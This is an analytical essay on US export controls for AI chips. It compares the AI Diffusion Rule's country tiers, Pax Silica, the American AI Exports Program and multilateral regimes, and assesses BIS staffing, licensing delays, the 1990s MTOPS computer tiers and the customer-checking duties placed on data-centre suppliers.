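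The public evidence about the UAE consists mainly of its promises and BIS's account of working with Emirati authorities on smuggling. The Singapore case, by contrast, has named defendants and published charges. In March 2025 CNA reported that a US Commerce Department inquiry had tracked organised chip smuggling from Malaysia and the UAE. There is little public evidence of how much Emirati customs has done about it since.

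Indonesia gave practical help without having a dedicated export control law. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in 2026 as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found unused server racks without chips, which suggested that the chips had never been installed. BIS nevertheless put Indonesia on its list. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and would examine data-centre companies more closely.

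All four Southeast Asian governments have reason to wonder how much Washington values cooperation. BIS has not published any procedure for getting off the list.

### Did Tier 2 countries turn to Chinese chips?

CSIS warned in early 2025 that Tier 2 countries might try a "Third Way" instead of choosing between the United States and China. Several countries would pool resources to develop cheaper chips for particular uses. These would be less powerful than Nvidia's best products but would run many ordinary AI applications, and using them would not require Washington's permission. CSIS also expected countries to make more use of freely downloadable Chinese models.

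It did not expect this to happen quickly. Huawei's chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's, and SemiAnalysis projected that China would make only 1.8 million of them by the end of 2025. American companies were on course to install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. CSIS thought the American scheme would hold as long as complying cost less than switching, alternatives remained too inefficient, and Chinese technology did not improve faster than Washington expected.

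CSIS expected the rule to hurt Malaysia most. In late 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) quoted analysts who expected demand there to favour American cloud companies and operators without Chinese links. An analyst at RHB Investment Bank also thought cloud providers might start buying chips from several suppliers, though not necessarily Chinese ones.

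This is weak evidence against CSIS's prediction. The analysts were forecasting in the first days of a new rule that encourages a shift towards American companies by exempting them from the licence requirement. CSIS had also assumed that the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the tiers. BIS dropped them instead, so Tier 2 countries never faced the permanent caps that were expected to drive them towards other suppliers. In any case, developing an independent chip would take longer than the time since January 2025.

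Many Southeast Asian companies have tried to use both American and Chinese technology. Okun and Viterale argue in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that this is becoming harder. They quote Greg Poling of CSIS, who thinks Washington is telling buyers of high-end American chips that they cannot have any Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule does not go that far, since it still allows some renting to Chinese companies.

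China can also pressure these companies. In May 2025 its commerce ministry warned that anyone who implemented American restrictions on Huawei's chips might violate Chinese law. A Malaysian data-centre company could therefore face penalties from Washington for using the chips, or from Beijing for refusing them.

### The American AI Exports Program

Since withdrawing the tiers, the United States has made two broader offers to foreign governments. Neither has the main features of an export control regime:

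| | Export control regime | American AI Exports Program | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Governments, with every member's consent | Groups of companies that the Commerce Department selects | Governments that sign a declaration |
| Common list of controlled goods | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to license exports | Yes | No | No |
| Notices of refused sales | Yes | No | No |
| Main benefit | Information and a say in the lists | American support for sales abroad | Closer cooperation on investment and supply chains |

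The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (23 July 2025) created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies can propose complete packages for foreign customers, including chips, data centres, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with measures such as loans and guarantees. The companies must still follow American export controls.

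*Promoting the Stack*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the program as in some ways an alternative to the AI Diffusion Rule, but concerned only with promoting exports. One purpose is to get countries that buy American chips to also run American models on them, when they might otherwise choose Chinese ones.

Unlike export control regimes, which coordinate governments that may need to refuse a sale, the program coordinates companies that want to make one. A country that buys a package does not promise other governments anything about its own exports. The country might become easier to monitor because American companies would help run its data centres, but that would depend on the contract.

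The same administration also sought large purchases through trade agreements. Under a 2025 package that included lower American tariffs on Malaysian goods, Malaysian companies committed to buying about $150 billion of American semiconductors, aircraft equipment and data-centre equipment over five years, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership*. A year later BIS required licences for many of the chips that Malaysian companies might want to buy.

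### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands attended the launch meeting but was not among the first signatories. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Paraguay joined in October, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU* (2026).

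Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* promise very little. They "encourage" joint projects, say they will try to give trusted partners access to AI technology, and recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies. The text has no list of goods, no licensing duty and no procedure for sharing information about buyers. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

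Like the Pax Silica declaration, export control regimes are not legally binding. Their members' promises are more useful for enforcement because they are specific enough to check, for example by seeing whether a government has put an agreed item on its national list. A government could sign the Pax Silica declaration and change nothing without breaking any commitment that another signatory could identify.

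The benefits are also mostly promises. When the UAE joined in January 2026, its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, said that membership would speed up American security reviews of Emirati investments and mentioned "structured" access to technology, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). In June Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, announced Pax Pass, a scheme for partners shipping AI products through Panama. The scheme might save a company time, but it does not entitle anyone to buy chips.

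On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed a further declaration in San Francisco, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. Five of the nine foreign signatories had been in Tier 2, and four of those (Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) belong to no export control regime. Pax Silica therefore includes countries that were outside both Tier 1 and the regimes.

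The signatories agreed on a definition of sensitive technologies that is much broader than a control list. It covers technology whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage, so an exporter could not use it to tell whether a particular chip needs a licence. The declaration also provides for working groups. One of the five proposed groups, on AI security and resilience, might in time agree on more precise rules, but none of the five has export controls in its proposed title.

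The next day, BIS announced that Singapore was on the list of countries with a higher risk of diversion. Singapore had been one of the first signatories of Pax Silica and had just signed the new declaration, but taking part did not protect it from a licence requirement.

Helberg tried to reassure Singapore on 1 December. In The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, he praised its cooperation and said "trustworthy entities" would continue to get American technology. But Helberg works for the State Department, and the Commerce Department issues the licences.

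## Administrability: what each arrangement asks of officials and firms

Whatever the US government promises a foreign government, companies still have to fill in license applications and licensing officers at BIS still have to decide them. A control that looks sensible in the regulations can fail because officials lack the staff to run it or companies cannot find out what they need to know.

A control is administrable if the people who apply it can do so correctly with the information, staff and time they have. Four tests help judge this. Officials and companies should be able to get the information they need to apply the control, as drivers can obey a speed limit because cars have speedometers. The control should not require more decisions than its staff can make. The right people should make those decisions; a company can decide faster than four government departments but has more reason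 to prefer a lenient answer. The control's numerical limits should not need constant revision, which is hard to avoid when chips improve every year.

A control can pass all four tests and still be a bad idea. A complete ban on chip exports, for example, would be very easy to administer.

### Keeping count for about 150 countries

The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to keep a running total of the computing power it licensed to each of the roughly 150 Tier 2 countries. BIS would add up the total processing performance (TPP) on its licences from the start of 2025 and announce on its website when a country had reached its allocation. Exporters had to calculate the total TPP of each order, state it in their application, and limit each application to one country.

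BIS could calculate the main figure, the total licensed for each country, from its own licences. But the allocation was meant to limit the chips installed in a country, which could differ from the number licensed. Suppose BIS licensed 30,000 H100s for a company in Kenya, which bought only 25,000 and later scrapped 3,000. Kenya would have had 22,000 of the chips, but BIS's total would have stayed at 30,000 unless someone reported the difference. Validated companies had to report lost, broken and resold chips twice a year. The regulations did not generally require this of ordinary licence holders, although BIS could have made it a licence condition.

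The count also included chips that companies shipped in the four months before they had to comply with the rule. Many Tier 2 buyers needed no licence in that time. Patel and colleagues said it was unclear how BIS would learn about those shipments, but thought companies might report them all at once, the next time they ordered chips.

In some cases the regulations did not state which policy applied. For example, if an Indian company had ordered chips for a data centre in Germany, one paragraph presumed approval because Germany was in Tier 1, but the next applied the country allocation because the company had its headquarters in Tier 2. Germany had no allocation, and the regulations did not state whether the chips would have counted towards India's.

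Under the low-volume exception, only the buyer knew whether it was still below its yearly limit. Officials could have caught a buyer that exceeded the limit only by comparing the certificates that different sellers sent in, and by then the chips would have arrived.

The job was probably still manageable. Most countries would never have come near 790 million TPP, so BIS might have had to watch only a dozen totals closely. It had also chosen the simplest way to share out an allocation, first come, first served, so officials would not have had to compare applicants' projects.

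Officials would have had to give the allocation figures more attention. Each allocation would have covered fewer chips of each new generation, so governments would have pressed for an increase at every yearly review.

### Nineteen conditions for a validated company

A company that wanted validated status had to satisfy 19 conditions. Twelve covered its background, its use of the chips and its reports to BIS, and seven covered security. According to Patel and colleagues, four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) had to approve each application, so decisions might have been slower than some companies hoped.

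Some conditions were easy to check. A data centre needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. An outside assessor had to certify its computer security every year, and BIS accepted only assessors who had already certified a cloud provider to the FedRAMP High standard. The company had to keep its records for five years and report any theft of chips in transit within 30 days.

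Other conditions required judgement. The company had to show either a credible plan for respecting human rights or a record of doing so. The company, its parents, its subsidiaries and their staff could have no ties, including joint research, to military or intelligence users of concern. A university spin-off with a Chinese research partner might have spent months working out whether it qualified.

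The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed thought applicants should design their checks around a "high probability" standard, under which a company is responsible for violations it should have foreseen as well as those it knew about. Applicants, including foreign ones, also had to follow US rules on investment in Chinese technology. The firm described this as voluntarily accepting US jurisdiction in exchange for advanced chips.

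One part of the BIS regulations required inventory reports by 15 January and 15 July, and another required a count of chips at each facility by 1 February and 1 August. A validated company would therefore have reported on much the same chips four times a year, with each pair of reports due about two weeks apart.

Cloud providers also had to know what their customers were doing, so that nobody from outside Tier 1 trained a model above the 10^26 threshold without permission. BIS advised providers to ask whether customers intended to export such a model. Patel and colleagues argued that this made confidential computing on clusters of 10,000 or more chips "effectively illegal", because providers had to monitor the work.

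These costs would have been lower for the largest American cloud companies, which already ran data centres for US government agencies and employed compliance departments. A new company in Vietnam would have had to start from nothing. Patel and colleagues called this regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. That term implies that the companies shaped the rule for their own benefit, but any strict security standard would probably burden large companies less.

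### One approval in place of many licences

The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defended the rule as one that "streamlines licensing hurdles for both large and small chip orders". For large orders, the streamlining came mainly from universal validated status.

Suppose an American cloud company planned three data centres in each of five Tier 2 countries and wanted to fill each one in two orders. With ordinary licences, it would have filed 30 applications:

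5 × 3 × 2 = 30

With universal status, the company would have filed one application and then 15 notices of new data centres. Each notice was due 180 days before the first shipment. Building a data centre usually takes longer than that, so the company could have sent the notice during construction.

How much universal status would have simplified licensing depends on the rules that applied before. An American company needed no licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia before 2025, so universal status there would mostly have replaced licences that the AI Diffusion Rule itself introduced. The White House had a better case for simplification in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where buyers had needed licences since 2023 and had waited months for them.

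American companies did not think the rule simplified export controls. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages that officials had drafted in secret, and argued that it would control technology already in ordinary gaming computers. His page count referred to the typescript. The version that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published in the Federal Register filled 41 pages and drew 67 public comments. The complaint about gaming computers was also weak, since the rule exempted gaming chips for Tier 2 buyers.

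In early January 2025, before BIS published the rule, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck wrote that it would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80 percent and hand the business to China. He also complained that BIS was regulating ordinary commercial cloud computing as though every customer were a threat. Oracle had more to lose than its rivals because its plans in Malaysia would have put it far over the limits. The 80 percent figure is also hard to believe. Patel and colleagues, who criticised much of the rule, thought it might not meaningfully reduce total chip shipments, because American cloud companies would build more at home and in Tier 1.

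The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, objected mainly to the process. Its president, John Neuffer, said he was disappointed that the government was rushing out such a large change days before a new president took office, without meaningful input from industry. He also feared that the United States would lose markets to competitors. Of the three objections from companies and trade groups, the complaint about consultation was the strongest on practical grounds, because exporters could have pointed out the overlapping paragraphs and duplicate reports before BIS made them law.

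### How many people BIS has, and how long they take

Any scheme that depends on licences also depends on the people who review them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS had 217 funded posts in 2013 in the unit that reviews applications and writes regulations, and 218 in 2024. Over roughly the same period, applications rose from 24,782 a year to 37,943. That raised the load from about 114 applications per post to about 174:

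24,782 ÷ 217 ≈ 114

37,943 ÷ 218 ≈ 174

BIS as a whole had grown from 403 posts to 585, but most of the new posts went to enforcement and to an office that protects American communications networks. BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed, and had last attempted one in 2016.

GAO also found problems in the licence review that four departments share. BIS kept some reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that only a few officials in the other departments could open. Officials in those departments said they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to trigger the dispute procedure, in which BIS had to share what it knew. BIS had also removed conditions from licences after the departments had agreed on them, saying the conditions were redundant or irrelevant to the sale. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations.

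BIS then lost funding and staff. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had given the bureau, 10.5 percent of its budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. By spring 2026 BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, since 2024, according to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a republished Bloomberg investigation. Nearly a fifth of the licensing and regulation unit had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for chip licences. Congress raised the budget by 23 percent for 2026, but mostly to hire enforcement staff.

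The available figures on waiting times differ widely:

| Who was counted | Period | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| All applications, according to BIS | 2023 | 38 days on average |
| All applications, according to BIS | 2024 | 60 days on average |
| All applications, according to BIS | 2025 | 62 days on average |
| SIA members' chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan | First half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
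| 31 large technology exporters surveyed by CSIS | Early 2026 | More than half reported an average above 180 days |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS pointed out that this was well within the 90-day limit and blamed a 43-day government shutdown for delays. The average covers only the roughly 30,500 applications that BIS processed, so an application still pending after a year would not have affected it.

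The survey, CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, has the opposite bias. It acknowledges that companies with bad experiences were more likely to answer, and many respondents sold to China, where licences raise harder questions. Companies that did not treat China as a main market still reported a median of 135 days, though only seven answered. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reported that some of its members had been waiting one to two years.

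The loss of staff may not be the main cause of the delays. If about 175 people remained in the licensing and regulation unit and processed 30,500 applications, the load per person was about the same as in 2023, when decisions took 38 days. The comparison is rough, since experienced officers work faster than their replacements, but it fits the accounts of current and former staff, who blame the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler. They told the American broadcaster NPR that he was personally screening every application for fear of a wrong decision, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said he had insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence, although BIS handles more than a hundred a day. But a person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that tighter control from the top had not caused a backlog.

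The people who make the decisions matter as much as the number of decisions. The AI Diffusion Rule settled many decisions in advance, such as approval below the allocation and refusal above it, so cautious officials had less to worry about. Individual review lets officials consider each buyer's circumstances, but it works only if someone is prepared to sign the licence. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior Commerce official, praised Kessler for replacing the country caps with confidential, stricter conditions for particular buyers.

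### The computer tiers of 1995

The United States had sorted the world into tiers before. In October 1995 President Bill Clinton announced a new system for exports of high-performance computers, which took effect in January 1996. BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, measured a computer in MTOPS, the millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Whether an exporter needed a licence depended on the computer's MTOPS and the buyer's tier:

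| Tier in 1995 | Main countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia, New Zealand | Never, but exporters kept records |
| 2 | Most of Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, South Korea, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia and other former Soviet republics, India, Pakistan, the Middle East | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, or 2,000 for military buyers |
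| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Always, with almost no chance of approval |

This was easier to apply than the 2025 tiers in one way. An exporter could look up a computer's rating and the buyer's country and know whether the sale needed a licence. In 2025 the decision on a licence application could depend on how many chips other companies had already sold to the same country.

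Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian or military, and some got it wrong. American computers soon reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licences. Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Officials from several departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Congress also ordered officials to check on every such computer after delivery.

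The notification threshold went out of date almost immediately. By 1999 an ordinary office server with a few processors could exceed 2,000 MTOPS, and Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough to fall under export restrictions. Officials were spending their time on machines that any business could buy. The President could not raise the threshold quickly, because the same law made him wait 180 days after reporting to Congress. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

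The licence thresholds stayed the same for almost four years, and then presidents raised them five times in two and a half years:

| Announced | Tier 2 (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
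| January 2001 | Merged into Tier 1 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | – | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Each increase took several departments months of work and started to go out of date as soon as the President announced it.

In 1999 Clinton also revised the country lists for the computer tiers, moving Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland from Tier 2 to Tier 1. The last three joined NATO that year. The 2025 rule put Poland in a second tier again.

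In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded that the system was ineffective, mainly because a country could link many computers below the threshold into a cluster as powerful as the machines it could not buy. GAO also found that MTOPS was an outdated measure, and that the government had never worked out which military uses became possible at which level of performance. Officials therefore had no principled way to choose a threshold and based it on what the market offered. GAO recommended that the Defense Department assemble a panel of experts to look for alternatives. In 2002 GAO criticised the government for not properly justifying the increase to 190,000 MTOPS.

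The scheme ended gradually. Once Tier 2 had merged into Tier 1, licence requirements based on the computer tiers applied only to Tiers 3 and 4, and few commercial machines reached the Tier 3 threshold. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure that Wassenaar's members had agreed on the previous December. BIS kept the names Tier 1 and Tier 3 in a licence exception for computers.

GAO's criticisms apply only partly to the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS limited each country's total computing power, so buyers could not get around the limits by clustering many weaker chips that were still above the control threshold. This required a running count, which the 1995 system never needed. BIS also gave a clearer reason for its numbers, tying the limits for validated companies to the cluster sizes it expected the most advanced models to need. But it was still trying to predict the pace of the industry two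 years ahead, and TPP leaves out memory, an omission that may come to seem as serious as the faults GAO found in MTOPS.

### Regimes, which have no quota to count

Members of an export control regime agree on which goods to control but not on how many each country may have, so officials do not have to count how many each country has received. A German exporter of machine tools can check its product against a published list, assess the buyer and apply to the German authorities without needing to know what Japanese companies have sold to the same country.

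Each government also handles only its own exporters' applications, so the work is spread across dozens of licensing offices, and a backlog in Washington does not delay a sale from Munich. The companies in the CSIS survey said that most allied governments decided applications within 60 days, compared with six to twelve months or longer in the United States. These companies knew about their competitors' experience mostly second hand and were trying to persuade Washington to move faster, so the difference may be smaller than they reported. It is still large enough that allied governments are plausibly faster.

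In a multilateral regime, the difficult decisions come early, when members have to agree on the control list, and Wassenaar reaches agreement too slowly for AI chips. Acting alone also has drawbacks. Under the computer controls of the 1990s, a single government could raise its thresholds quickly, but then had to raise them again a few months later.

Governments that agree on a control list may not enforce it equally well. BIS completed 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of them after delivery, and officers at American embassies carried out about 88 percent of them. Few other governments attempt checks on that scale. A small regime member may have only a handful of officials to cover more than a thousand dual-use items, and the regimes have no inspectors of their own.

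Regime members also need officials to attend the technical meetings, report refusals and answer other governments' questions. Bloomberg reported that the BIS office responsible for working with allies on export controls was completely vacant. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department whether it was still sending representatives to the four regimes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In its annual report, BIS described its efforts to align foreign controls with American ones, mostly through trade agreements, and admitted that gaps remained, particularly over chipmaking equipment.

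For companies, the main burden is doing the same work several times. A manufacturer with factories in Germany, Japan and the United States deals with three licensing authorities, three sets of forms and three policies on unlisted goods. But because the lists largely match, its engineers usually need to classify each product only once. Classification was simple under the AI Diffusion Rule because its definitions applied worldwide, but the manufacturer would have needed separate systems for certificates, national totals and validated customers.

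### Finding out who rents the data centre

The United States has moved the other way since 2025, asking for fewer licences and more investigation by companies. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified this shift in the guidance that accompanied the withdrawal of the tiers. Fewer sales would need licences, but BIS expected companies to do much more to check their customers. The November 2026 rule made those checks a legal duty.

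According to Holland & Knight, a company that sells advanced chips to a foreign data centre must now obtain information about the operator's customer checks, including whether anyone in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Ownership often appears in company registers, but control can rest on a contract, a loan or the right to appoint directors, which may not be recorded there or anywhere else.

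The supplier also has to consider its customer's customers. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who ultimately benefits from the computing, whether an intermediary is training a model for a restricted company, and whether an acceptable use has changed since installation.

Suppose an American server maker sells 500 servers to an operator in Thailand that has 40 business customers. One customer is a Singaporean software company that trains models for clients it does not name. The server maker has no contract with the software company and no right to see its files, so it has to ask the operator, which has to ask the software company, which may have promised its clients confidentiality. The operator may also hesitate to give its customer list to a supplier that sells to its competitors.

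If the operator cannot or will not answer, the supplier cannot plead ignorance. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale both read the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a restricted use, so the supplier would need a licence to go ahead. The National Law Review describes an unanswered question more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. The difference could matter a good deal, because a supplier might resolve a red flag with other evidence, such as public ownership records, whereas a presumption might force it to apply for a licence or cancel the sale.

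The presumption is useful because the control applies only to suppliers who know about the restricted use, so without it their safest policy would be to ask nothing. But it treats an operator with something to hide the same as one that has signed confidentiality agreements or one that rents out space and has never known who uses the machines. An operator with nothing to hide may lose its suppliers until it has rewritten its contracts.

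A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that any later change to a restricted use needs permission from BIS, and must keep records of the operator's checks. Manufacturers abroad cannot avoid the controls by building a controlled chip into a larger product, because BIS does not let them treat the chip as a minor American component. BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for particular customers or destinations.

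BIS itself has fewer figures to maintain than it had under the tiers. It has no national totals to track and one main threshold, 12 million TPP. That number will still age. It equals about 760 H100s, but only 200 of the GB300s that Nvidia brought out later:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, smaller and smaller installations will need a licence as chips improve. BIS might want this, since 200 newer chips can do as much arithmetic as 760 old ones, but it would also receive more applications from businesses with no interest in training advanced models.

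Companies will need help interpreting all this. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) reports that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. However, BIS staff answered 35,516 phone calls and emails in the 2025 fiscal year, 4,755 more than the year before, which suggests that this kind of help increased. The rise could equally mean that companies found the regulations harder to understand.

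The deadline for existing data centres will put pressure on both BIS and operators. Operators that already provide significant computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS must review their applications alongside the new ones for Brazil and Southeast Asia. An operator that applied on the first day, 19 November 2026, and waited 62 days, the average in 2025, would get an answer on 20 January. If it waited 180 days, as many of the companies in the CSIS survey had, the answer would come on 18 May, three months after the deadline.
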